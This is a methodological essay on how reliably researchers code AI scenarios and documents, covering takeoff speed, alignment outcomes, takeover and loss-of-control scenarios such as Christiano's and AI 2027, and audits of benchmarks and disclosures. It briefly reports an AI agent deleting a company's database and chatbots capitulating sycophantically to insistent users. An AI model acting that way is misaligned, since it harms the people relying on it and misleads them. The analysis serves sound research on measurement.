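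Codebook B also leaves room for disagreement within a team. Sarma and colleagues suggest that *AI 2027* may be consistent with gradual takeoff, because reaching human-level AI soon does not mean the next steps will be discontinuous. A coder who found the story's progress rapid but smooth could therefore code it as slow. The slowdown ending is even harder to code, because people in general benefit but a committee controls the most powerful technology in the world. One coder may consider that a loss of control, while another may think elected governments still have enough influence over the committee.

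### Silence, branches and conditions

Christiano's story gives no dates. Clarke and Martin call its takeoff slow, whereas *Definitions for Conditions* calls it moderate, but both labels describe rapid change without a sudden jump. The substantive difference is that the moderate category specifies a duration, from many months to less than a decade. Christiano comments that fast progress would make the problems worse and that he would be worried even with several years to respond. A coder could read those years as the length of the takeoff or as an example of a period that might still be too short.

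A story can lack a takeoff code for different reasons. Christiano left the duration vague, Carlsmith deliberately covered every speed, and a story in which AI never reaches human level has no takeoff to describe. If coders mark all three as "unclear", the researcher can't tell an analysis that applies to slow takeoff from a story with no takeoff at all.

Branching stories can inflate disagreement between coders. The endings of *AI 2027* share events until autumn 2027, so a coder who misdates human-level AI will make the same mistake for each ending. Treating the endings as separate texts when calculating agreement therefore counts one misunderstanding as two disagreements.

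A scenario's endings can also differ on the variable that seems to define it. In Özcan and colleagues' "The Plateau", AI progress stalls because developers run short of good training data, and a leading company then bets on one enormous training run. In the ending called "A Bright Winter", the run achieves only modest gains and investment collapses. In "Decentralised Mayhem", it produces a much more reliable AI agent, and rivals soon catch up. A coder who relied on the scenario's title would record stagnation for both endings.

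Many claims about takeoff are also conditional. The 18-month takeoff in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is based on a company devoting half its computing power to making AI more capable and 5 per cent to safety. The paper uses its model to examine what happens if the company slows down. Safety researchers would then know more by the time AI reached each level of capability, but the world would spend more months exposed to the danger at that level. Coding the model as an 18-month takeoff would treat one of the company's options as a prediction.

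A code of "failed" also omits uncertainty about a scenario's outcome. Clarke and Martin give perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the AI systems in Christiano's story leave some humans alone. When a commenter objected that scenarios near the boundary might not be as bad as the classification implied, the reply conceded that this takeover could be ambiguously bad and that something like modern civilisation might continue.

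### Error or ambiguity

On one view, coders disagree because some of them are wrong, and better training would fix this. The exchange about Carlsmith's report supports this view. The respondent mistook a refusal to make an assumption for the opposite assumption, and pointing out the difference resolved the disagreement. The disagreement over "Flash economy" also disappears once everyone uses the same definition of speed.

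On another view, coders sometimes disagree because the text supports more than one reading. They could share a definition, find the same passages in the slowdown ending and still disagree about whether people in general keep control. A rule that control by a committee always counts as failure would make them agree, but the coder who changed their answer to follow the rule would not be correcting a mistake.

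Some disagreements come from coders' slips and others from ambiguity in the text. Slips caused most of the disagreements in Beher and colleagues' experiment, but ambiguity may well matter more in AI scenarios, because fiction can leave an ending open on purpose and forecasters often avoid committing to a single outcome. Researchers can distinguish the two causes by giving coders a shared definition and showing them each other's evidence. A coder who missed a date will usually change the code, but one who reads an ending differently may have no reason to.

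If some disagreements are valid, describing a grid requires a third label, "contested", besides "empty" and "occupied". A cell is contested if one defensible reading puts a story there and another leaves it empty. The two takeoff rules and two alignment rules in the example can be combined in four ways. Each of the six possible cells is occupied in at least one combination and empty in at least two, so all six are contested, even though the collection contains only three stories.

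This standard needs limits, or a vague enough story could fill any cell and no combination would count as missing. The researcher should be able to name the story, the definition and the passage that supports the reading. Part 1 of Christiano's "What failure looks like" meets that test for the cell for slow takeoff and failed alignment, because its takeoff is slow by Clarke and Martin's definition and it describes people losing control. If that cell were marked as empty rather than contested, a planner might commission a new scenario about gradual failure without knowing to read Christiano's first.

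## Agreement reported by studies of AI stories and predictions

No one appears to have published an agreement coefficient for takeoff speed or alignment outcome across a collection of AI scenarios. Clarke and Martin sorted their seven takeover stories themselves and relied on readers for corrections. The closest evidence comes from researchers who coded fictional AIs, newspaper articles, students' visions of the future, and forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Few of them measured agreement, and some who did published only a figure combined across variables, which can hide very low agreement on a single variable.

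### Scoring fictional AIs

The project most like a scenario grid is *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022), which catalogues 115 AIs chosen with the help of Japanese critics and a writer. The AIs range from a cyborg in a 1912 story to one controlled by slime mould in a 2019 story. Two experts scored each AI on nine traits, including friendliness to humans, consciousness, ability to learn and human shape, using five-step scales. An AI shaped like an animal, for example, scored 0.25 out of 1 for human shape. Kappa was 0.86, and Osawa and colleagues concluded that the data were accurate enough to analyse.

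Friendliness is the trait closest to alignment outcome, but Osawa and colleagues report only a combined kappa of 0.86 for all nine traits. Nine traits and 115 AIs make 1,035 pairs of scores. If the experts would have agreed on 35 per cent of these by chance, a kappa of 0.86 means that they disagreed on about 94. In the worst case, all 94 disagreements were about friendliness, and the experts agreed on the friendliness of only 21 of the 115 AIs. The disagreements were probably more spread out, but we can't tell from the combined kappa. Osawa and colleagues also don't say whether they weighted kappa, and weighting could raise it considerably on a five-step scale.

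Cluster analysis, which groups similar items, then sorted the AIs into four types: simple machines, humanlike characters, "buddies" such as intelligent vehicles, and infrastructure. The infrastructure type has an average friendliness of 0.82, yet it includes Skynet, the network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Most of the other AIs in that type must therefore be friendly, and an expert who misjudged a few hostile ones could make the whole type look harmless.

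Osawa and colleagues had planned to score 11 traits, but after discussion they decided that two did not fit on a scale. These were "maker", the number of people or organisations involved in creating the AI, and "independence" from humans. The difficulty with independence is worrying for anyone coding scenarios, because the trait overlaps with whether people keep control of their future, which is what alignment means under some definitions. They left both traits out of the kappa but used them in the cluster analysis that produced the four types. This probably did little harm, since the types did not differ significantly on either trait.

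The paper also gives two different counts of works by period, an inconsistency that a kappa would not reveal. In the text, 14 of the works appeared before 1945, 64 between the war and 1995, and 37 after 1995, but the table that divides the four types by period has 12, 74 and 29. Both sets total 115. A publication date needs no interpretation, so the mistake probably happened when someone added up the works.

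### Categories without a published test

Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, analysed 1,039 articles about AI and automation from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. They sorted the coverage into ten frames, from "Gate to heaven" to "Frankenstein monster", and found it more optimistic than pessimistic. They developed the frames while reading the articles and report no agreement figure.

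Two of the darkest frames differ in whether people have already lost control of the technology, which matters for alignment outcome. In "Kasparov syndrome" they may lose control, and in "Frankenstein monster" they already have. But Cools and colleagues illustrate each frame with a machine or algorithm that takes people's jobs, so a second coder working from these descriptions could easily confuse the two. That would not affect the overall balance of optimism and pessimism, but it would affect any claim about how often newspapers describe control as already lost.

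In *Instant Futures*, Kloetzer and Kloetzer (2025) asked Swiss students to imagine a place they knew well in 30 years' time, first in a future they would dislike and then in one they would like. Two coders discussed a first coding of 58 of the 176 stories and settled on categories, which the authors then applied to all of them. They report no agreement coefficient, but for some questions they recorded "maybe" as well as "yes" and "no", which shows where the doubtful cases were. They coded 13 per cent of the desirable futures as "maybe" for harmony with nature, and 31 per cent for an inclusive and supportive society.

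The doubtful cases affect one of the study's main findings. Kloetzer and Kloetzer worried about stories in which every problem has been solved without explanation, because these seemed to be "constantly growing" as a share of the desirable futures.

| Course year beginning | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 5% | 16% | 33% | 38% |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 11% | 26% | 50% | 44% |

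If "maybe" counts as "yes", the pattern is still far more common at the end of the period than at the start, but it becomes less common in the last year. With only 18 to 32 stories a year, a few borderline codes can change the trend.

Kloetzer and Kloetzer also found no recognisable cultural source in 36 per cent of the desirable futures, and concluded that students lack positive fiction to draw on. But a coder who didn't know the film or novel behind a story would also have coded it as having no recognisable source. After coding, the researchers sensibly read the notes some students had written about their inspirations, to see whether they had missed anything important, but they don't say how often they had.

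Dividing texts between coders can also make differences between the coders look like differences between the sources. For *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, two authors coded texts from the messaging platform WeChat and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, including whether each text treated AI as a risk or an opportunity. They both coded 20 random listings from each platform, compared their results and "reached an agreement". They then appear to have taken one platform each. If so, a difference between WeChat and Zhihu could partly reflect a difference between the two authors, and readers can't tell from "reached an agreement" how large that difference might be.

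International comparisons carry a similar risk, because coders could agree well across the whole sample and still read one country's newspapers differently from the rest. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* adapts Cave and Dihal's typology of hopes and fears about AI to compare newspapers in four countries quantitatively. It finds more dystopian stories in Britain and the United States, and more utopian ones in China and India. A comparison like this needs agreement figures for each country as well as each category.

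Researchers who derive categories from the texts themselves need to test them with outsiders. In *The six scenario archetypes framework*, Fergnani and Song (2020) derived six archetypes from 140 science fiction films using grounded theory, a method in which researchers build up categories by repeatedly comparing the material. They want organisations and communities to use the archetypes to create scenarios (*Discovering Six Novel Scenario Archetypes in Science Fiction Films*, 2020), but those users will not have taken part in the discussions that produced the categories. The most informative test would therefore be to give new coders the six descriptions and a set of films, and see whether they sort the films in the same way.

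*The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, by Peiro, Loup and Aroles, combines computational text analysis with interpretive reading of films. A program that counts words will produce the same counts every time, but people still have to decide which archetype the counts represent, so studies that use software also need to test whether coders agree.

### Stated, inferred and graded traits

Agreement figures for individual variables give a better idea of what coders find difficult. *Potential of UK and US newspapers for shaping patients' knowledge and perceptions* reports these figures for ten items that two coders applied to 56 articles about diabetes medicines, a tenth of the collection.

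| Item | Choices | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the article state a risk? | 2 | 96% | 0.93 |
| Does it state a benefit? | 2 | 95% | 0.88 |
| Main theme | 8 | 91% | 0.88 |
| Does it include a quotation? | 2 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Slant | 4 | 86% | 0.80 |
| Key perspective | 9 | 84% | 0.77 |
| Main voice | 7 | 84% | 0.77 |
| Quality of information | 3 | 84% | 0.75 |
| Main source of information | 7 | 75% | 0.67 |
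| Main claim | 3 | 75% | 0.60 |

Kappa averaged 0.88 for the three items where coders recorded only whether something appears in the article, compared with 0.75 for the other seven. This fits the expectation that coders agree more about what a text states than about what they have to infer. But the coders also agreed more about an article's slant, which is a matter of judgement, than about its main source, which many articles presumably name. They may have disagreed about sources because they had to choose one out of several. Coders face the same problem when they have to record the main outcome of an AI scenario with two endings or many AI systems. With only 56 articles, however, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

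Coders also seem to find it easier to judge whether something is present than how much of it there is. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* (Albergaria, Russo and colleagues, 2025) covers 630 newspaper articles, press releases and scientific papers. Coders recorded whether each document contained any of five kinds of speculation, for example about whether alien life exists, and any of three kinds of promise, for example that scientists will soon detect it. In the articles and press releases, they also recorded who was speculating or promising.

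Two coders tested the scheme used by Albergaria and colleagues on 56 documents in English. One of them and a third coder tested it on 17 news stories in Portuguese and Spanish. Average alpha for the main categories was 0.82 in English and 0.81 in the other languages, and it was slightly higher for attribution. The coders also graded how speculative each statement was, but Albergaria and colleagues left these grades out of the results because agreement was too low.

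Takeoff speed resembles those grades, because coders who agree that AI surpassed humans must still judge how quickly it did so. Coders often have to infer alignment outcome from the ending. They will therefore probably agree less on both than on the typical variable in these two studies, although the evidence comes from articles about medicines and astronomy, not AI scenarios.

Osawa and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.86 even though all nine of their traits were graded and some, such as consciousness, had to be inferred. In practice, several of the traits were close to yes-or-no. For example, the average score for network connection was 0.98 for infrastructure and between 0.02 and 0.11 for the other three types. Such easy scores would raise a combined kappa even if the experts had trouble with consciousness or friendliness.

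The astrobiology averages are also less certain than they appear because they include a rare category. Promises that scientists will detect alien life appeared in 0.5 per cent of papers, 1.7 per cent of press releases and 3.3 per cent of news articles. At those rates, the 56 English documents would contain about one example. Alpha for that category would be 1 if both coders noticed the example, zero if only one did, and undefined if neither did. One coder's reading of one document could therefore change an average of eight categories by more than 0.12.

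The published alphas were measured after the coders had reviewed their disagreements and agreed on adjustments. Albergaria and colleagues don't make clear whether they then coded new documents or recoded the old ones. If they recoded the old ones, Krippendorff's objection to agreement reached through discussion applies to the figures, and a new pair of coders would probably agree less.

### Variables that drop out of the record

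Albergaria and colleagues were right to leave out grades that their coders could not assign consistently, and they were open about it. But their article reports a coefficient of 0.82 for the categories they kept and none for the grades they dropped. The two traits that Osawa and colleagues considered unsuitable for a scale have no coefficient either. If researchers publish coefficients mainly for the variables that worked, the published figures will make coding look more reliable than it is.

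Suppose a team tests ten variables, and five have an alpha of 0.85 and five have an alpha of 0.60. If the team publishes only the first five, readers will see an average of 0.85, although the average for all ten was about 0.73.

Luck exaggerates the effect. Suppose two coders test a variable on 56 texts, and the variable has three equally common categories and a true kappa of 0.70. The measured kappa has roughly a one in ten chance of being 0.80 or higher. If a team tests ten such variables, the chance that at least one reaches 0.80 is about two in three, and the published kappa for any that do will be too high.

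Dropping a variable from a scenario grid also removes its cells. If coders could not agree on takeoff speed and the researcher left it out, nobody could mistakenly report that the cell for slow takeoff and failed alignment was empty. But the finished grid would contain only variables that were easy to code, such as the number of AI systems in each story, and readers might not realise that anyone had tried to code takeoff speed. If the researcher published the agreement coefficient for takeoff speed, the next team would know that the variable needs a better definition.

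### Recoding predictions of human-level AI

Researchers have more than once analysed the same predictions about when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 of these, which two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Armstrong alone reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Vaguer phrases required judgement. For example, "within thirty years", written in 2012, becomes 2027 if treated as a range and 2042 if treated as a deadline.

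Some predictors mentioned only superintelligence or only a partial form of AI. Armstrong used their dates unchanged as dates for human-level AI, because both kinds of prediction were rare and about equally common. This is reasonable for estimating a typical date but not for studying takeoff speed, because using the same date for human-level AI and superintelligence leaves no interval to measure.

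Armstrong and Sotala could not report agreement because they had no second coder's dates to compare with Armstrong's. They published their spreadsheet and encouraged readers to make their own estimates. AI Impacts later revised the collection, as described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that were not about general AI, and some that seemed to have been collected in a biased way. It also removed the combined results of large surveys, since people who volunteer a prediction in public may differ from people who answer a questionnaire. After a few additions, 65 predictions remained.

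AI Impacts also read the predictions by a different rule. For each statement, it recorded the earliest year by which the person implied AI was more likely than not to exist, the latest year by which they implied it was not, or both. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both years, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second, 2080.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's dates, original collection | 2040 | 2030 |
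| Armstrong's dates, revised collection | 2046 | 2030 |
| AI Impacts' rule: AI more likely than not | 2067 | 2037 |
| AI Impacts' rule: AI less likely than not | 2067 | 2033 |

Changing the collection of predictions moved the mean by six years and left the median unchanged. Changing the reading rule moved the mean by another 21 years and the median by three or seven years. These shifts don't measure disagreement between coders, because the first change altered which predictions counted and the second altered what the coder was asked to record. To measure that disagreement, a second person would have to apply Armstrong's rule to the same 95 predictions without seeing his dates.

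Both rules can misrepresent what people meant. AI Impacts points out that Armstrong's midpoints could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although the speakers probably had similar dates in mind. Its own rule would record "AI will obviously exist before 3000AD" as a prediction for the year 3000. Coding one of 65 predictions as 3000 instead of 2050 raises the mean by almost 15 years but doesn't change the median, which is why AI Impacts considers the means fairly meaningless. A scenario grid is as sensitive as the mean, since moving a single story can fill or empty a cell.

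### A misread column

The 2012 paper also concluded that experts and non-experts make similar predictions. Of the 62 predictions it attributed to experts, 21 (34 per cent) placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39 per cent). In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) reported that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It had a column headed "expert authority", which marked exactly 62 predictions, but this was one of eight columns recording how each person had arrived at a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

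"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a prediction relied only on the intuition of an expert, either the predictor or someone the predictor had consulted. An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert, while an outsider who relied on a researcher's hunch counted as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Grace found about ten entries with labels that were obviously doubtful as indicators of expertise. Mixing up two groups makes them look more alike, so the resemblance between "experts" and "non-experts" was weak evidence that actual experts and non-experts were similar.

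Even if two coders had agreed perfectly on which predictions relied on expert authority, Armstrong and Sotala could still have misread the column when they analysed the results.

The correction does not show that the original conclusion was false. AI Impacts had divided the predictors into four groups, and Armstrong calculated the share of each that placed AI 10 to 25 years away. It was 54 per cent for researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), 27 per cent for other AI researchers, 47 per cent for futurists and 13 per cent for everyone else. These percentages, and the overall figure of 36 per cent, fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. If both groups of researchers count as experts, 37 per cent of expert predictions fell in that range, as did 35 per cent of the rest.

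Experts and non-experts look alike on this measure only because the combined figures average over large differences within each group. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose that range. The groups are small, and AI Impacts classified people by their apparent research areas and activities, using categories it calls ambiguous. Reclassifying one of the eight predictions in the last group could change its share by more than ten percentage points.

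Grace does not remember exactly how the mistake was discovered, but had been using the spreadsheet extensively for other work. If Armstrong and Sotala had published only their graphs, nobody outside the project could have counted the 62 entries in the wrong column.

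## Studies that code documents and conclude that something is missing

Researchers have also coded other kinds of AI documents to find what is missing from them, and some measured agreement between coders more thoroughly than anyone has for AI scenarios. These researchers mainly report absences, such as a topic that developers rarely report or a feature that no benchmark covers, so they face the same difficulty as a researcher who reports an empty cell.

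In at least one field, hardly anyone checks such findings. Beher and colleagues looked at literature reviews in ecology and conservation. Only three of the 26 most cited reviews reported a reliability check or mentioned that one was important, and none of the 24 most recent did. This count is also a finding that something is missing, and they give no agreement figure for it. It is probably about right, because researchers who run a check normally describe it in their methods, although a few may have run one without saying so. The difference between three and none could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence that newer reviews are worse.

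### Topics that developers rarely report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what developers disclose when they release an AI model. They scored 186 sets of release documents on seven topics, including bias, privacy, carbon emissions and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A topic scored 0 if the developer reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for results with enough detail to understand how the developer got them. They scored 248 later sources, mostly by outside researchers, the same way. Of the 186 sets of release documents, 171 (92 per cent) scored 0 on working conditions and 154 (83 per cent) scored 0 on privacy.

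Sixteen annotators scored the items, usually alone, but pairs independently scored 390 of them. Those 390 were all seven topics for 20 randomly chosen models and 250 items from the later sources. Ordinal alpha was 0.75 for the release documents and 0.83 for the later sources. The two annotators gave the same score 85 per cent of the time and were within one point of each other 96 per cent of the time.

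These figures support the overall finding better than the finding on any single topic. Reuel and colleagues report no alpha for individual topics, and a random sample of 20 models would include, on average, fewer than two that disclosed anything about labour, with about a one in six chance of including none. Scores of 0 and 1 are also hard to tell apart, because a "generic" reference to a topic scores 0 and a "vague" mention of an evaluation scores 1. Annotators disagreed on 57 items, 42 of them by one point, but readers can't tell how many of those 42 were disagreements between 0 and 1. Ordinal alpha treats a disagreement between 0 and 1 as smaller than one between 0 and 3, although the choice between 0 and 1 determines whether the topic counts as missing.

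Even so, the finding on labour would hold despite many errors, because a claim that something is rare can survive mistakes that would disprove a claim that it doesn't exist. If the annotators had overlooked half of all disclosures about labour, the true number would be 30 out of 186, or 16 per cent, which is still very low.

Reuel and colleagues also checked whether strict or lenient annotators could explain why developers' own reports scored lower than outside evaluations. They added a term for each annotator to their statistical model, and the gap remained on all seven topics. When they also allowed for items that were hard to score, differences between items were larger than differences between annotators on five of the seven topics. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from particular documents, not only from how strict the annotators were. The result for labour deserves little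 weight because the data include no outside evaluations of labour to compare with the developers' reports. The test also could not detect a mistake that all the annotators shared.

The date of the search matters too. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report but published fairness results a year and a half later. A coder who scored only the release documents would correctly record a gap at release but would miss that it later closed.

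### A feature that no benchmark tests

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two outside coders score eight features of 11 benchmarks, most of them standard tests of how well AI models do what people want. Each feature was scored 0 (absent), 1 (partial or incidental) or 2 (explicitly measured). All 11 benchmarks scored 0 for "verification support", which means testing whether a model helps users check its answers, for instance by citing sources or admitting uncertainty. Five more benchmarks, added in an extension, also scored 0 for it.

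The coders gave the same score in 81 of the 88 cases in the main audit, for a kappa of 0.85, or 0.87 with the extension. But almost all the evidence behind these figures comes from the seven features other than verification support. Both coders gave verification support a 0 every time in the main audit, so its kappa is undefined. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the complete agreement as the finding.

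In the extension, the coders disagreed about HELM, a broad set of language-model tests. One gave it a 1 for verification support because it includes measures of the quality of a model's explanations. The other gave it a 0, arguing that those measures serve researchers rather than users, and the final score was 0. The coders therefore agreed on 15 of the 16 benchmarks, but kappa for verification support, the paper's headline feature, is zero because only one coder ever scored a benchmark as having it.

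The scoring rules partly support the first coder, because a benchmark earns a 1 if it includes explanations or rationales but doesn't test whether they help users check an answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues can reply that the rules also count only help aimed at users. Both readings are defensible, and neither coder gave any benchmark a 2. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that none of the 16 benchmarks explicitly measures verification support than for the claim that the feature is completely absent.

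The lowest kappa in the audit, 0.58, was for whether a benchmark tests how models handle unclear requests. The coders disagreed on three of the 11 benchmarks, but two of these disagreements were minor, because both coders thought the feature was present and differed only over whether to score it 1 or 2. Vishwarupe and colleagues published every disagreement, so readers can merge scores of 1 and 2 and recalculate. Doing so raises kappa to 0.81 for this feature and 0.90 for the whole audit.

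### When doubtful cases count as absent

The audit's procedure favoured zeros. Coders had to support every 1 or 2 with a quotation, but a 0 needed no evidence. In borderline cases they took the more cautious reading, so six of the seven disagreements in the main audit ended with the lower score, and three of those six became zeros. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this conservative, and it does prevent them from crediting benchmarks with features they lack. But their main conclusion is that features are missing, and for that conclusion the cautious choice in a borderline case would be the higher score.

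How the coders settled disagreements made little difference. The final table has 58 zeros out of 88 entries, and it would have had 55 if a point from either coder had been enough to avoid a zero. The default score of 0 matters more where the coders never disagreed, because two people who follow the same instruction will both write 0. For unclear requests, Vishwarupe and colleagues say a benchmark scores 0 "unless it explicitly evaluates" the ability, yet five benchmarks kept a 1 for incidental coverage. If the coders had applied the rule literally, those five would have scored 0 and only one of the 11 benchmarks would have had the feature.

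A default rule for implied cases can raise both agreement and the number of gaps. Suppose two coders check 100 texts for a feature. Twenty texts state it, 50 clearly lack it and 30 only imply it. The coders always agree on the 70 clear cases. Without a rule for the implied cases, each coder independently marks the feature as present in half of them. With a rule to mark it as absent, each coder follows the rule nine times out of ten.

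| Rule for implied cases | Agreement | Kappa | Texts each coder marks as lacking the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 0.67 | 65 |
| Code as absent | 95% | 0.85 | 77 |
| Code as present | 95% | 0.89 | 53 |

Either rule takes kappa past 0.80, but they produce very different numbers of gaps.

When coders can record a zero without giving evidence, the zero can also hide a mistake, such as the overlooked passages and unticked boxes in the conservation experiment. Beher and colleagues found that raters agreed well on whether a paper contained a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the results depend on the assumptions. They agreed poorly on which type it was, mainly because the relevant passages were scattered through the paper and each rater had noticed only some of them. Anyone who used a single rater's codes to look for neglected types of analysis would have counted some types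 as missing from papers that contained them.

Vishwarupe and colleagues anticipate the objection that their choice of categories guaranteed their result. They reply that the categories are not neutral and that a different set would produce a complementary audit. This is a reasonable defence of their choice of features, but it does not justify counting doubtful cases as absent.

### Reviews of scenarios

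Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed how computing researchers use scenarios to explore the effects of new technologies. They searched one digital library and a set of conference proceedings and found 555 records. Two authors screened abstracts in rounds of 50 until they reached a kappa of 0.94, and then one of them screened the remaining 355 alone. After reading 119 papers in full, the team kept 59.

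The 0.94 applies only to decisions about which abstracts to keep. To classify what the papers did, three authors worked on the definitions until they agreed, and they report no coefficient for that classification. Some findings concern very small categories. Only five papers gave participants at least an equal partnership with the researchers, and only two used scenarios written by language models. A coder can usually tell who wrote a scenario, but has to judge from a paper's description whether participants were equal partners or merely collaborators. A second reader could plausibly move one or two papers into or out of the group of five. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree with their choices, and they published their coding documents.

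Screening errors could matter as much for the smallest categories. At a kappa of 0.94, two screeners would disagree on about 2 per cent of abstracts, or seven of the 355 that one author handled alone. If half of the seven were exclusions the other author would have reversed, and half of the restored papers survived a full reading, the review would gain about two papers. That is trivial next to 59, but it is as many as the whole category of scenarios written by language models. Excluding anything shorter than a full paper removed 167 records, a far larger number, and Barnett and colleagues say that many of the extended abstracts among them would have been relevant.

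Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, come closer to mapping AI scenarios and finding an empty region. For a "playbook" on humans losing control of AI, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 they considered concrete, meaning that they could put a cost on the outcome from a published estimate or their own rough calculation.

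Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 by severity and by persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). None cost less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they took from an American assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. They infer that "loss of control" doesn't cover smaller incidents, such as a recent case in which an AI agent deleted a company's database. They use this to argue against a broad reading of the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

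The inference is weak because 28 of the 40 scenarios were left off the chart. Even if the 12 charted scenarios had been drawn at random from the 40, and seven of the 40 cost less than the threshold, the draw would have missed all seven about 6 per cent of the time. But the 12 were not chosen at random. Stix and colleagues note that extinction passes their test easily because its cost is simple to calculate, whereas they left out human disempowerment as too uncertain. That exclusion probably rules out stories like part 1 of Christiano's "What failure looks like", in which people gradually lose control.

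Another part of the chart had to be empty because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, which put every scenario on the diagonal. A severe but brief disaster could not have been plotted as severe but brief, however many authors had written about it.

Placing the scenarios also took a lot of judgement, and the methodology describes no independent second reader. One scenario ends with biological weapons "throwing the world into chaos". Stix and colleagues put the cost at about $14 trillion by assuming a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. They also counted Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and a paper by Dung as extinction scenarios, although the outcome in both is permanent disempowerment, with extinction as one form of it. A second reader who strictly applied their rule excluding disempowerment might have dropped both, leaving two extinction scenarios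 instead of four.

Most of these judgements would not affect the claim about small incidents, since an estimate of $14 trillion could be a thousand times too high and still be above the threshold. A scenario in the appendix, in which an AI steals "billions of dollars", is much closer to the threshold at $3 billion, although according to a footnote the cheapest scenario on the chart costs $30 billion. Stix and colleagues have a better argument about the European code that doesn't depend on the chart. The code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which implies a significant effect on the European market.

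### Silence in reports, benchmarks and stories

Treating silence as absence makes most sense for the social-impact study, because its subject is what developers report. A release document that doesn't mention labour is an instance of the gap being studied. The inference is also fairly safe for benchmarks, because benchmark papers normally describe what is scored. If a paper never mentions verification support, the benchmark probably doesn't test it. The inference is less safe for stories. A story that doesn't say how long takeoff lasted still has a takeoff of some length, and its author may have expected readers to work it out.

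The audit and the social-impact study show that coders can reach the usual reliability thresholds when they look for documented features. Coders of stories may not do as well, because they have to infer more.

Takeoff speed also has no natural zero. A coder who is unsure whether a benchmark has a feature can write 0, but one who is unsure about takeoff speed has to choose a speed or leave a blank, and either choice can leave a cell empty. For example, a codebook might allow "slow" only for stories with dates more than five years apart, and "failed" only for stories where the AI pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Both rules would be easy to apply, but they would exclude Christiano's story from the cell for slow takeoff and failed alignment, because it has no dates and its AI systems pursue the targets their developers set.

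## Codebooks, coder training and checks for a claim of emptiness

Researchers can try to reduce coding errors by rewriting the rules and training the coders. Both tend to raise agreement, but higher agreement may mean only that the coders have learned to give the same answers.

### Before and after a revision

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) reports agreement between coders before and after a change to the coding rules. The three researchers, who also worked on the benchmark audit, studied how chatbots respond when a user states a contested opinion and then insists on it without new evidence. Outside coders judged each dialogue on three variables. Scoping is whether the reply describes its view as partial, and signalling is whether it points out a conflict with other views or with the evidence. Repair basis is the reason for any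 change in the chatbot's position.

Kappa for repair basis was low in the pilot, so the researchers revised the rules for that variable. Coders now had to quote the reply to support a code of "principled" and had to choose "capitulation" when the reason was unclear. They could also use a new code for borderline cases.

| Variable | Pilot, 30 dialogues | After revision, 60 dialogues | Second chatbot, 30 dialogues |
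|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Signalling | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Repair basis | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The researchers kept the pilot dialogues separate from the main set, so the coders could not have improved by remembering their earlier answers. But kappa also rose by 0.07 for scoping and 0.13 for signalling, whose rules had not changed. Practice is one possible reason. Passonneau, Habash and Rambow (2006), in *Inter-annotator Agreement on a Multilingual Semantic Annotation Task*, found a strong learning effect early in their project. If kappa for repair basis would have risen by about 0.10 without the new rules, those rules account for roughly half of its rise. This estimate is loose because coders scored repair basis only when the chatbot changed its position, so the pilot figure probably rests on fewer than 30 dialogues.

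Some of the remaining gain may come from the default of coding unclear cases as capitulation, since a shared rule for doubtful cases tends to raise agreement. Coders classed 49 per cent of the first chatbot's changes of position as capitulation. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the prevalence of capitulation a lower bound, but the default makes the figure more likely to be too high. If coders flagged each use of a default, researchers could calculate agreement with and without those cases.

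A second comparison had more mixed results. Webb, McColley and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice*, tested two versions of a codebook for students' written reflections on their courses. Two researchers coded 92 responses with the old version and 44 others with the new. Each code combined a topic, such as an assignment or a classmate, with one of four levels of reflection, from reporting an event to rethinking an earlier view. Among the 16 codes that had a kappa for both versions, kappa rose for 11 and fell for five, although the paper's text mentions only one exception to the improvement. Only two codes reached 0.667 under the new version.

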